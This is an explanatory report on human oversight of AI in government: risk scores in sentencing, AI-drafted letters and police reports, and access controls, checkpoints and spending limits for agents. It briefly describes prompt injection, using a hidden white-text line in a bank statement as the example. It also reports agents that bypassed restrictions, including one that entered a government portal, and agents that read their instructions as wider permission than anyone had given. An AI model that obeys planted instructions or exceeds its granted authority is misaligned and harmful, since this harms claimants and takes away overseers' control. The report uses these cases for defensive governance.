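Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The charges arose from a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His presentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's record and an interview. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the assessment in sentencing violated his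 right to due process, partly because COMPAS's developer treated its method as a trade secret and he could not challenge it.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the score. They may consider it when deciding, for example, whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community or what conditions of supervision to impose. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score must not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

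The court wrote part of what this report calls a declaration when it named permitted and prohibited uses of COMPAS in sentencing. It did so partly because the tool's developers had not designed it for sentencing, and corrections departments used it to plan treatment and supervision.

The court also required presentence reports to include warnings to the judge that COMPAS was not made for sentencing, that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret, and that the scores describe groups of offenders, not the individual. The reports also had to disclose that some studies had raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.

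The trial judge in the case had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, which is hard to distinguish from using it to decide on prison. The Supreme Court was satisfied because he had other reasons and later said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but a judge cannot easily know whether a score changed his sentence, for the same reason that an asylum official cannot report being influenced by a missing fact.

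There seems to be no published comparison of Wisconsin sentences before and after the warnings. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the wording in an experiment. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 real cases for which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions to grant or refuse bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language made essentially no difference, nor did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

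Only a combination of strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers clearly made participants less likely to follow the advice. They then relied more on their own intuition, even where it was wrong. An agency should therefore check whether a safeguard helps officials reject wrong recommendations and keep right ones, not just whether they reject more. A general warning does not help them tell the difference.

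The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail rather than sentences. A judge also has to give reasons that a higher court may read. The experiment is still the best evidence on these warnings, and it suggests that the court's restrictions on use matter more than its warnings.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people being able to perform this oversight, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

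That evidence includes his own earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and they could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Using the score also led them to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

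Green's more serious claim is that oversight rules do harm, because they make it easier to adopt faulty tools. An agency proposes a risk score, and critics object that it is secret, biased or untested. The agency replies that an official will always make the final decision. This seems to answer the objections, so the agency goes ahead without fixing any of the faults. When someone is later hurt, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who failed to catch the error.

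*Loomis*, which Green discusses, fits this pattern. The court knew that the program's method was secret and that nobody had validated it locally. It allowed the score partly because judges could weigh it and disagree with it, even though the secrecy made it harder for them to know when to disagree.

Green wants institutions to take on the main responsibility, though he does not propose removing people from decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

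One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which agencies can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four requirements. The overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. An IPIC reviewer has power, since she can reject a recommendation, but her self-control is more doubtful if she is tired, rushed and facing extra paperwork for disagreeing. A judge reading a COMPAS score also has power, but lacks understanding. Checking these requirements is more useful than asking whether a human was "in the loop", because it shows what the agency should repair. Many existing arrangements would fail the test, which supports much of Green's case.

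*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks for such repairs in the user interface and in how employers organise oversight work. Its proposals draw on workshops and theories of job design, so they still need testing and do not prove that a redesigned screen prevents errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is closer to Green. It treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interfaces second, and argues that naming a manager who does not understand a system and cannot change it does not make anyone properly responsible.

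A stronger reply is that officials make mistakes without algorithms too, and someone who follows good advice too readily may still decide more accurately than she would alone. That could justify using a tool with imperfect oversight, but only if there is evidence that the tool is good at the particular task. Agencies often point to the human reviewer when they lack that evidence.

Human review can also be worth having even if it catches few errors, because a claimant can tell an official about her brother's €600 and the official can change the outcome. She can't do that if the score is applied without an official. This is a good argument for keeping a person with real authority in the process, but it does not show that the official's presence makes the tool safe.

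Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, which should have to test whether its staff catch a recommending system's errors before it relies on them to do so. The experiments give the agency no reason to assume that they will, although they do not show that people can never oversee such a system.

His institutional approach has a recent British counterpart. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes authorising each system only for specified uses, with a new assessment if anyone wants to repurpose it. He also proposes regular audits and an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Audits and a regulator matter because Wisconsin's judges already have a list of permitted uses, but they largely have to police their own compliance.

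## Drafting: text that an official adopts and signs

A draft has no effect until someone with the authority to adopt it does so. If the grants assistant writes a refusal and no official sends it, the claim is still open. Once an official signs and sends the letter, it is the agency's refusal, as if she had typed every word. If the claimant appeals, the agency cannot say that the reasons were only the software's.

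When an official signs a letter, she puts it into effect and vouches that she has read it and stands behind it. The letter takes effect even if she hasn't read it, so an agency can issue validly signed letters that nobody has checked.

### What the letter contains

Some letters contain no decision. An official can check "We received your claim on 3 March and will reply within 20 working days" by glancing at the case record. The refusal letter in the hardship claim also contains a recommendation, so "drafting" alone is too vague a declaration to cover it.

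A finished letter is also harder to reject than the line "Proposed outcome: refuse", because an official who disagrees with the letter has to write another one. The letter probably anchors her more strongly too, since it includes an argument.

The reasons can be wrong even when the official agrees with the outcome. Suppose the official reads the claimant's letter on page 31 and doesn't believe that €600 belongs to the brother, because no payment from him appears on the bank statement. The draft says only that savings exceed €2,000. She believes this and agrees that the claim fails, so she signs, even though the draft leaves out the reason that settled the claim. The claimant concludes that nobody read her explanation and appeals by repeating it, when she needed proof of the payment.

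The agency can prevent this with a more exact declaration: "Draft decision letters from the outcome and reasons the official has entered. Do not add to them or change them." The assistant would still choose the wording and the order, but the official would make the decision before the assistant drafted the letter, rather than by agreeing with a draft.

### What drafts leave out

The best evidence on drafting comes from medicine, where hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees the message and the draft, edits or ignores the draft, and sends a reply.

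*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients need. The study drew on 146,000 exchanges at a US hospital and had clinicians write careful replies to 300 of the patients' messages. Software then checked each draft against the clinician's reply, counting anything missing from the draft as text the clinician would have to add and anything unmatched in it as text she would have to delete. With minimal instructions, three small models produced drafts that covered 26% of the clinicians' content on average, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Models had particular trouble asking patients for more information.

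These scores make the drafts look worse than they are, because two good clinicians would also write different replies. When the researchers compared only the themes of the replies, such as reassurance or test results, the combined score rose from 10% to 58%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take doctors longer than writing a reply themselves, but this is an inference from the amount of text they would have to change, not from timing them.

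The missing questions are the most worrying finding for a grants agency. The best reply to the hardship claim may be a request for proof that the €600 is the brother's, rather than an award or a refusal. If the assistant tends to answer when it should ask, it will draft a refusal, and an official could improve every sentence without noticing that she should ask for proof instead.

### What reviewers change

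Reviewers who know the facts at first hand tend to correct a draft's substance more than its wording. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, studied 200 notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations and clinicians had then edited. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved changes to tests or procedures, 30% changes to symptoms, and only 7% changes to tone or expressed certainty. Clinicians also reorganised and condensed the text.

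These clinicians had been in the room with the patient, so they could compare the draft with their own memory. A grants official knows the claimant only from the file, and the draft gives her a reason not to read the file closely. The sample contained only notes that someone had edited, so it cannot show how often clinicians missed something.

Reviewers change much less when the draft is about a general question. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising drafts from GPT-4o. When they could edit the text directly, the surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts (76%) unchanged. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong". In the drafts they edited, the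 surgeons made 39 deletions and only 14 additions, so the model largely determined what the answers covered.

Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, nevertheless rated those based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of those where surgeons could edit a draft. Leaving a draft unchanged is therefore not always negligent. But a hospital can end up telling every patient "one week" without anyone having chosen that as its policy.

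In ordinary clinical use, the share of unedited drafts can be much lower. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians left 143 of 960 drafted notes (15%) untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual physicians' average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects their specialties, but an agency that looked only at the overall figure would miss the people who change almost nothing.

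Clinicians often ignore AI drafts when they can. Providers at NYU Langone Health who saw a draft started from it 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Stern. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital whose software did not let them send a draft immediately. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of it. Those replies took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies written from scratch. The clinicians spent less time writing but more time reading.

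Most of the NYU clinicians chose to start from a blank page most of the time. A grants agency that opens every case with a finished letter removes that option. It should at least let officials choose between the two, and their choices would also show managers which kinds of letter the assistant drafts badly.

### Errors that get through

In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, published an early test in *The Lancet Digital Health* using GPT-4, 100 hypothetical patient queries and six radiation oncologists. According to TechTarget, they concluded that clinicians had to review the responses before sending them. Later work has looked more closely at what errors such responses contain and whether reviewers catch them.

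In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a physician examine 100 drafts from Stanford's patient messaging system, and the physician found errors in 57, mostly in clinical reasoning. That overstates the usual rate, because the researchers took half the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged, and the checker flagged only about 22% of drafts overall. Even an improved version of the checker found only 59 of the 102 errors the physician identified. A second model may be a useful extra check, but it would be a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

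In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each worked from that draft. Five removed the error, and the least experienced physician left it in. A single error cannot establish a miss rate, but this one is a warning to any agency that gives routine letters to its newest staff.

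Newer models write better drafts. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing where the replies came from. Drafts from Epic, a supplier of patient record systems, averaged 2.95 out of 5, while a hospital-run system averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing the better drafts. The study did not establish that those drafts were safe. As with recommendations, reviewers may also become less careful when a system has a good record.

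### Police reports and California's SB 524

A police report is evidence, and officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers may rely on it long after the officer's memory has faded. *SB 524* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that software such as Axon's Draft One can draft the report from the officer's body camera audio, and that the officer must then review and finalise it. Like the clinicians in Guo's study, the officer was there and can correct the draft from memory. But audio does not record a silent gesture, and an officer who reads a fluent account before writing her own may find it hard to notice what is missing.

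California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on official reports written fully or partly by AI. Each report must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The signer of an ordinary letter makes no such explicit confirmation, so readers have to assume it.

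The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text that AI alone produced, so a version that an officer has already corrected does not count. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and what footage went into the report.

The required sentence is the same whether the software wrote the whole report or one paragraph, so a reader learns little from it. The saved draft is far more useful. A defence lawyer who obtains it can compare it with the signed report and ask the officer why, for example, "he stepped towards me" appears only in the final version. She may have remembered something the microphone missed. But the law counts only the signed report as the officer's statement, so the lawyer cannot present the draft as her earlier account. This is fair to her, since she should not have to answer for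 words she never adopted.

An earlier version of the bill, from March 2025, would have required agencies to keep every draft, not only the first, according to LegiPlex. The first draft alone still shows how the officer's final text differs from the software's, but not whether she made the changes herself or had the software rewrite the passage. Kate Chatfield, director of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth", as the California State Senate reported. The defence can test that narrative against a saved draft.

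### Two court orders that nobody had reviewed

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings containing errors caused by their staff's use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that Judge Julien Neals's opinion in New Jersey attributed invented quotations to court cases. Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case.

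Both judges explained themselves in letters prompted by questions from Senator Charles Grassley. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case. Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and without telling anyone. That research ended up in a draft that his chambers released as the court's opinion, though his case is not clearly one of AI drafting.

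Each judge said that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, and that this one had entered the public record before any review. Wingate called the cause "a lapse in human oversight". The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings. Neither judge explained in his letter how a signed ruling could have skipped review. The tax judge in the *Evans* case, by contrast, said he had satisfied himself that his AI summaries were accurate.

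The parties noticed the errors. In Mississippi, the defendants asked the court to clarify its order, and the court replaced it with a corrected version three days after issuing the original. In New Jersey, the defence lawyers wrote to the court 22 days after the opinion appeared. Litigants with lawyers have people paid to check quotations, but someone refused by a grants agency usually doesn't.

The judges chose different remedies. Neals put in writing a ban on generative AI that he had previously only told staff about, and said he had strengthened his review process. A written ban makes a breach easier to prove, but it does not reveal an intern's undisclosed use of ChatGPT. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff must attach printed copies of all cited cases. That check works even if nobody admits to using AI. Since both judges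 blamed the release of the wrong document, the check would be stronger if the court's filing system accepted only a version that the judge had marked as final.

### Where Irish departments draw the line

Irish government departments have set different limits on drafting. Ministers described them in answers to Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament, and The Irish Times collected the answers. In these answers, "representations" are requests to a minister on behalf of a member of the public or an organisation.

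| Department | What staff may use AI for | What they may not use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Research, initial drafts and support for decisions | The minister named no prohibited texts |
| Transport | First drafts of some official documents | Replies to parliamentary questions and representations |
| Children | Drafting with approved tools, if staff disclose it | Drafting anything without human oversight |
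| Finance | As an aid only | Government memos, parliamentary replies, representations and speeches |
| Public Expenditure | Background research | Text that goes into those same documents |
| Agriculture | The minister named no permitted uses | Policy documents, speeches, parliamentary replies, press releases and other official documents |

Transport's rule is the easiest to follow because an official knows when she is answering a parliamentary question, and so does anyone who later checks her work. "As an aid" is much vaguer. An official who asks AI for three paragraphs and rewrites one might honestly describe it as an aid. Public Expenditure avoids this problem by letting AI inform the writer but not supply the text, although its research can still influence which facts she includes.

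Enterprise lists "supporting decision making" alongside initial drafts, so its general permission covers recommending as well as drafting. The minister added that staff remain fully responsible for all outputs, which makes clear who answers for a mistake but does not make mistakes less likely.

The prohibited texts are mostly ones that could embarrass a minister. None of the answers specifically mentions letters that refuse someone a benefit or a permit. The similar wording of several answers suggests that Nash asked about speeches, press releases and parliamentary replies, so the departments may have other rules for decision letters. However, an agency that copied these lists would have stronger safeguards for its press releases than for its letters to claimants.

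### Laws and regulations

A draft law affects far more people than a letter, but more people usually review it before it takes effect. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes several projects that use AI for supporting tasks rather than to write the law itself. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested AI for writing first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. A reviewer can check each note against the clause it explains. In Italy, a project backed by the Chamber of Deputies uses AI to summarise committee amendments and check bills against drafting standards.

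The US Department of Transportation has gone further. One of its lawyers, Daniel Cohen, said the federal government planned to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting the supporting text for new rules. That text has to explain why the agency is making the change. If officials choose the rule first and a model then writes the justification, the published reasons may not be the ones that persuaded anyone. The refusal letter that omitted the official's real reason had the same fault.

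Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that this could expose rules to legal challenge. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has not followed the required procedures. Wallach objects only to governments using AI to cut corners, not to their using it in general. Judicial review is a safeguard, but it happens only after the agency has adopted the rule and someone has sued.

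### Showing that a signature was a real adoption

A signature does not show whether the official spent any time reviewing the letter. To show that she did more than sign it, the agency needs the assistant's original draft, the letter as sent, and the name of the official who approved it. Comparing the two texts shows what she changed. For decision letters, the agency should also keep the outcome and reasons she entered before the assistant wrote the draft, because nothing else in the record shows who chose the outcome.

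An acknowledgement letter that an official signs unchanged is no cause for concern, and a refusal signed unchanged may also have been right. But if one official changes nothing in 400 refusals while her colleagues correct one in ten, a manager should check some of hers against the files. The agency should not set a target for edits, because staff could meet it with trivial changes, such as replacing "cannot" with "are unable to".

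The named official must also have been able to refuse to sign. She needs access to the whole file, the authority to reach a different outcome, and enough time to write a different letter. If a junior colleague prepared the text with the assistant and a manager signed it, the record should name both, so that the agency can ask each what they checked.

California's rule on retaining drafts of police reports would also suit letters. The agency should keep the assistant's draft for as long as it keeps the letter, because an appeal may come months later, when the official no longer remembers whether she or the assistant wrote the sentence about the claimant's savings.

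## Acting: changing records, sending messages and spending money

An agency can also let the grants assistant send letters and release payments itself, without waiting for an official's signature.

### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools. A tool is a function of some other program, such as "send letter" in the agency's email system or "approve payment" in its accounts system. The model only produces text, so it cannot pay anyone by itself. It acts through a loop, which *AI Insights Agentic Workflow*, a UK government explainer, breaks down into planning, execution and re-evaluation. For a hardship grant, the loop would go roughly like this:

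1. The software gives the model a goal ("Process claim 4471") and a list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language.
2. The model works out a plan and writes a request to use one of the tools, such as "approve payment, claim 4471, €900".
3. The software passes the request to the accounts system with a credential, a password or digital token that shows who is asking and what they may do.
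4. The accounts system checks the credential, makes the payment and returns a confirmation.
5. The model reads the confirmation and chooses its next step, until it reaches the goal or gives up.

Nothing outside the assistant changes until the accounts system makes the payment, so the accounts system is a good place to put a limit.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that an agent can make a bad plan, request a tool that does not exist, or give the right tool the wrong input. A request for a non-existent tool fails. Wrong input is more dangerous, because if claims 4471 and 4417 are both open, the accounts system cannot detect that the assistant has mixed them up.

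Acting also lets one error harm more people. Kannan, writing in The Indian Express, cites Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot that answers more than 8,000 questions a day from Indian farmers about support schemes. The ministry could extend it to look up a farmer's records and then to prepare, submit and track applications. Kannan argues that each step would need a new level of administrative authority, since looking up records means handling personal data and submitting an application is an administrative act. A farmer can check the chatbot's answer with someone else, but may not find out that it submitted a wrong application until a payment fails to arrive.

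### Where the review goes

With the other three uses, an official can judge the summary, score or letter before it has any effect. An agent may take dozens of steps on a claim without her involvement. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight must then cover the process as well as each result. The agency must ask whether the limits around the agent are suitable, and be able to monitor the agent and step in while it runs. They add that outcomes become harder to attribute to anyone, because responsibility no longer attaches to a single moment of decision.

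An official can still review the assistant's work before a run, at set checkpoints during it, or afterwards. Before the run, she might approve the wording of an acknowledgement the assistant will send to every new claimant. At a checkpoint, the assistant stops and waits for her. Afterwards, she can read the log and correct any mistakes.

Reviewing actions afterwards takes little effort, but it works only for actions that someone can undo. An official who reviews a case on Friday can correct a wrong date in the record with little harm done, but she probably can't recover €900 that the claimant has already paid to a landlord. A wrong refusal is no easier to undo, since by Friday the claimant may have borrowed the money at a very high interest rate or lost their flat.

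Reviewing before the run depends on good tests, and few exist. Rystrøm and colleagues report that no current evaluation accurately measures how well agents do administrative work. Agents' abilities are also uneven, so success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another. An agency would have to run the assistant on its own closed claims, with the tools disconnected, and compare the assistant's requests with what officials did.

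### Turning the authorised task into technical limits

The declaration sets out what the assistant is allowed to do, but the agency's access controls determine which actions it can actually take. These controls are ordinary computer security settings, most of which long predate language models.

The assistant needs its own account. The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an official's login, and *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as already common. Suppose the assistant uses a grants officer's login and refuses 30 claims. The log will show only that she refused them, and she cannot easily prove that she didn't. The assistant also gains all her permissions, including any power to release payments, even if the declaration doesn't authorise it to use that power.

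An agent with its own account should still be traceable to a person. IMDA recommends tying each agent to a supervising agent, a user or a department, and recording whether it was acting independently or on someone's behalf. Users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that when an agent's owner leaves, the department should pause the agent, deactivate it or formally assign it a new owner. According to IMDA, current login systems do not work well when one agent serves several users with different permissions, or when an agent creates other agents to do part of its work.

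Least privilege means giving an account only the access that its task requires. An assistant that summarises hardship claims needs to read the files of open claims, but it does not need to see closed claims or staff records, or to edit anything. Access should also be short-lived. NIST warns that anyone who finds a long-lived key can use it, and that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief can do much less with a token that works for one claim and expires after ten minutes.

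The agency should also list the tools the assistant may use, so that the software rejects requests to use any other. The list is useful only if each tool is narrow. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, which operate a browser and a computer much as a person would. A browser logged in to the case system may look harmless on the list, but it would let the assistant do almost anything.

Even a narrow tool can have side effects. The Government of Canada's guide includes an illustrative case of an agent that sorts service requests and is meant only to draft replies. Some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved, so during a busy period the agent starts closing requests that still need work. In a second version with good safeguards, the agent runs in "draft only" mode and cannot change a request's status, yet it still triggers closures when demand surges. An alert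 and a tested way of reopening requests limit the damage. The case is presumably invented, but the problem is realistic, and an agency should test what each tool triggers in the receiving system before relying on the tool's name.

Spending ceilings need to cover totals as well as single payments. If the assistant may approve up to €1,000 at a time, the accounts system will reject its request to pay €9,000 to a claimant who asked for €900. That ceiling would not stop a fault that pays the same €900 grant 50 times, €45,000 in total. With a second ceiling of €20,000 a day, the accounts system would block further payments after the 22nd.

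Neither ceiling protects claimants from wrong refusals. Refusing a claim costs the agency nothing, so the assistant could wrongly refuse all 40 of the day's claims without coming near a spending limit. An agency that thinks of risk mainly as losing money will miss this. The simplest remedy is to let the assistant award grants within the ceilings but not refuse claims.

### Why the prompt is the wrong place for a limit

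The agency could write all of these limits into the assistant's instructions, for example "Never approve more than €1,000", and the model would probably follow them most of the time. But these instructions are only text, and the model also reads a lot of other text while it works, where an attacker can hide different instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, a claimant could upload a bank statement with a line in white type telling the assistant to approve her claim in full.

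The Government of Canada advises treating such material as data to analyse, never as instructions. That is good advice, but a language model cannot follow it perfectly. The accounts system does not read the bank statement, so nothing written in it can raise the system's limit.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unintended activity by AI systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) argues for putting limits in the receiving service. His main concern is agents that citizens send to deal with public bodies. He wants the service to check who sent the agent and whether its owner's permission covers the exact action, then to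 apply its own caps and ask the owner again before anything unusual or irreversible. The service may be unable to tell a hijacked agent, which would not stay within its permission, from a well-behaved one. The same reasoning applies when the agency's own assistant contacts the agency's accounts system.

Banks may also set their own limits. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

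Agents can exceed their authority without being attacked. In 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions and entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them.

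Vague tasks make this more likely. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the centre's warning that agents may pursue a goal in undesirable ways if nobody has clearly defined the goal or how they should reach it. The instruction "Clear the backlog of hardship claims" is dangerous because an agent could follow it by refusing every claim.

An agency also cannot assume that technical controls will contain an agent, because the NCSC warns that agents can find weaknesses in them. For higher-risk uses, it therefore recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only the resources its task requires and network connections are blocked by default. The organisation should also be able to halt the agent immediately. The switch for doing so must be outside the agent, as the Government of Canada points out, and so must the log, which the agent should not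 be able to change.

### Permissions for the grants assistant

The table applies these controls to the hardship scheme. Each column shows what the assistant's account would allow if the agency had authorised it for that use.

| Permission | Summarising | Recommending | Drafting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a note for the official | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
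| Save a draft letter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send a letter | No | No | No | Only acknowledgements and awards, from approved templates |
| Approve a payment | No | No | No | Up to €1,000 each and €20,000 a day |

The notes and drafts have to go into a holding area that only officials read. If the assistant wrote its notes straight into the case record, it would be changing a record without approval, and other software might act on the notes.

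The email system can enforce the restriction on letters because the approved templates have blanks only for a name, a date, a claim number and an amount. If the assistant could write freely, the email system could not reliably recognise a refusal.

The columns for summarising and recommending are identical because both tasks need the same permissions. The assistant has to read the file and write a note, whether the note says "Bank balance €2,300 (p. 12)" or "Savings above the limit, refuse". The computer system stores both as text, without distinguishing between them. Access controls can therefore stop the assistant from acting, but not from putting a recommendation in a summary.

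They do little better with drafting. An assistant that is only permitted to write notes can still put a complete refusal letter in a note, ready for an official to copy. An assistant with permission to save drafts can choose the outcome while it writes, even if the declaration requires the official to choose it first.

The agency can narrow the gap by replacing the free-text note with a form that accepts only amounts, dates, page numbers and passages copied word for word from the file, which the software can check against the original. The assistant then has nowhere to write a recommendation such as "refuse". It could still influence the official by leaving out the claimant's letter or putting it last, so somebody has to compare a sample of its notes with the files. Locking down the payment system enforces only the part of the declaration about acting, though an agency that has done so can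 easily believe it has enforced the whole declaration.

Overly generous permissions also make misuse look normal. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from six American, Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British security agencies includes scenarios in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or change contracts while the audit log looks legitimate. The log is accurate, because the account was allowed to approve those payments. An agency still has to review its logs, but a reviewer who looks only for forbidden actions will miss this kind of misuse.

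### Choosing the checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Users may also add their own checkpoints. The Government of Canada wants a person to review any step in which an agent sends, publishes or approves something, spends money or updates records, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible.

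Under a strict reading of either rule, an official would have to approve every letter and payment for the hardship scheme, so the assistant would only draft letters and propose payments. Most agencies should probably give an assistant no more authority than this for decisions on claims.

The rules seem too strict for routine messages. Nobody can unsend an acknowledgement, but a wrong one does little harm. An official who approves 40 identical acknowledgements a day is not really checking them. It makes more sense for her to approve the template once and for the email system to send nothing else.

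Too many approval requests also make officials less careful with the important ones. If the assistant asks permission to update the record, send the letter and release the payment for each claim, officials will face up to 120 requests a day. NIST calls the result consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login notifications until she approves one. When an official approves an action by reflex, the log entry is little evidence that anyone checked it, but the official is still responsible.

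One way to cut the number of requests is to approve a whole plan instead of each part. An official could see the decision, the letter and the amount for a claim on one screen and approve them together, reducing 120 requests to 40. NIST mentions AI companies that are working on approved "flight plans" of this kind. Designers for GOV.UK, the British government's website, are exploring a similar idea for members of the public in *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*. Their sketches include a screen where the user sees what information she is about to share and swipes to start the plan. A swipe is harder to do absent-mindedly than a click, though people presumably get used to swiping too.

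IMDA suggests keeping approval requests short and clear instead of attaching long logs. This is sensible, but a short request, like any summary, can leave out facts that matter. If the approval screen shows "Savings €2,300, limit €2,000, refuse", the official will probably approve it without learning of the letter on page 31.

The spacing of checks matters too, because errors accumulate over a long run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, offer a simple way to work it out. Suppose that each step is correct with probability at least *p*, as long as the earlier steps were correct. Then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. If the agency wants this probability to stay at or above a target *τ*, the longest stretch it can allow between checks is

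*L\** = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the answer is 13 steps.

If the assistant took six steps on each hardship claim and got each step right 98% of the time, it would get all six right in only about 89% of claims. Roughly 1,100 of the year's 10,000 claims would contain an error. To have at least a 95% chance of no errors between checks, the agency would need someone to check the work after every second step.

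The formula is useful mainly as a warning about how quickly good odds get worse. An agency is unlikely to know *p* for its own casework until it has measured it, and the formula treats a misspelt name and a wrongful refusal as the same kind of error. It is also little help in deciding where to put checks. In an illustration with 100 steps, Li and colleagues assume that a check fixes 99% of the errors it meets. With a check every 13 steps, the risk that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, the risk of failure is at most 1%, partly because there is only one check to fail. These are different kinds of failure, so the lower percentage is not enough reason to choose the single check, which would come too late if the assistant had sent the letter at step 20. Li and colleagues therefore want a check before every irreversible action, and for a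 grants agency this matters much more than regular spacing.

### Comparing scales of autonomy

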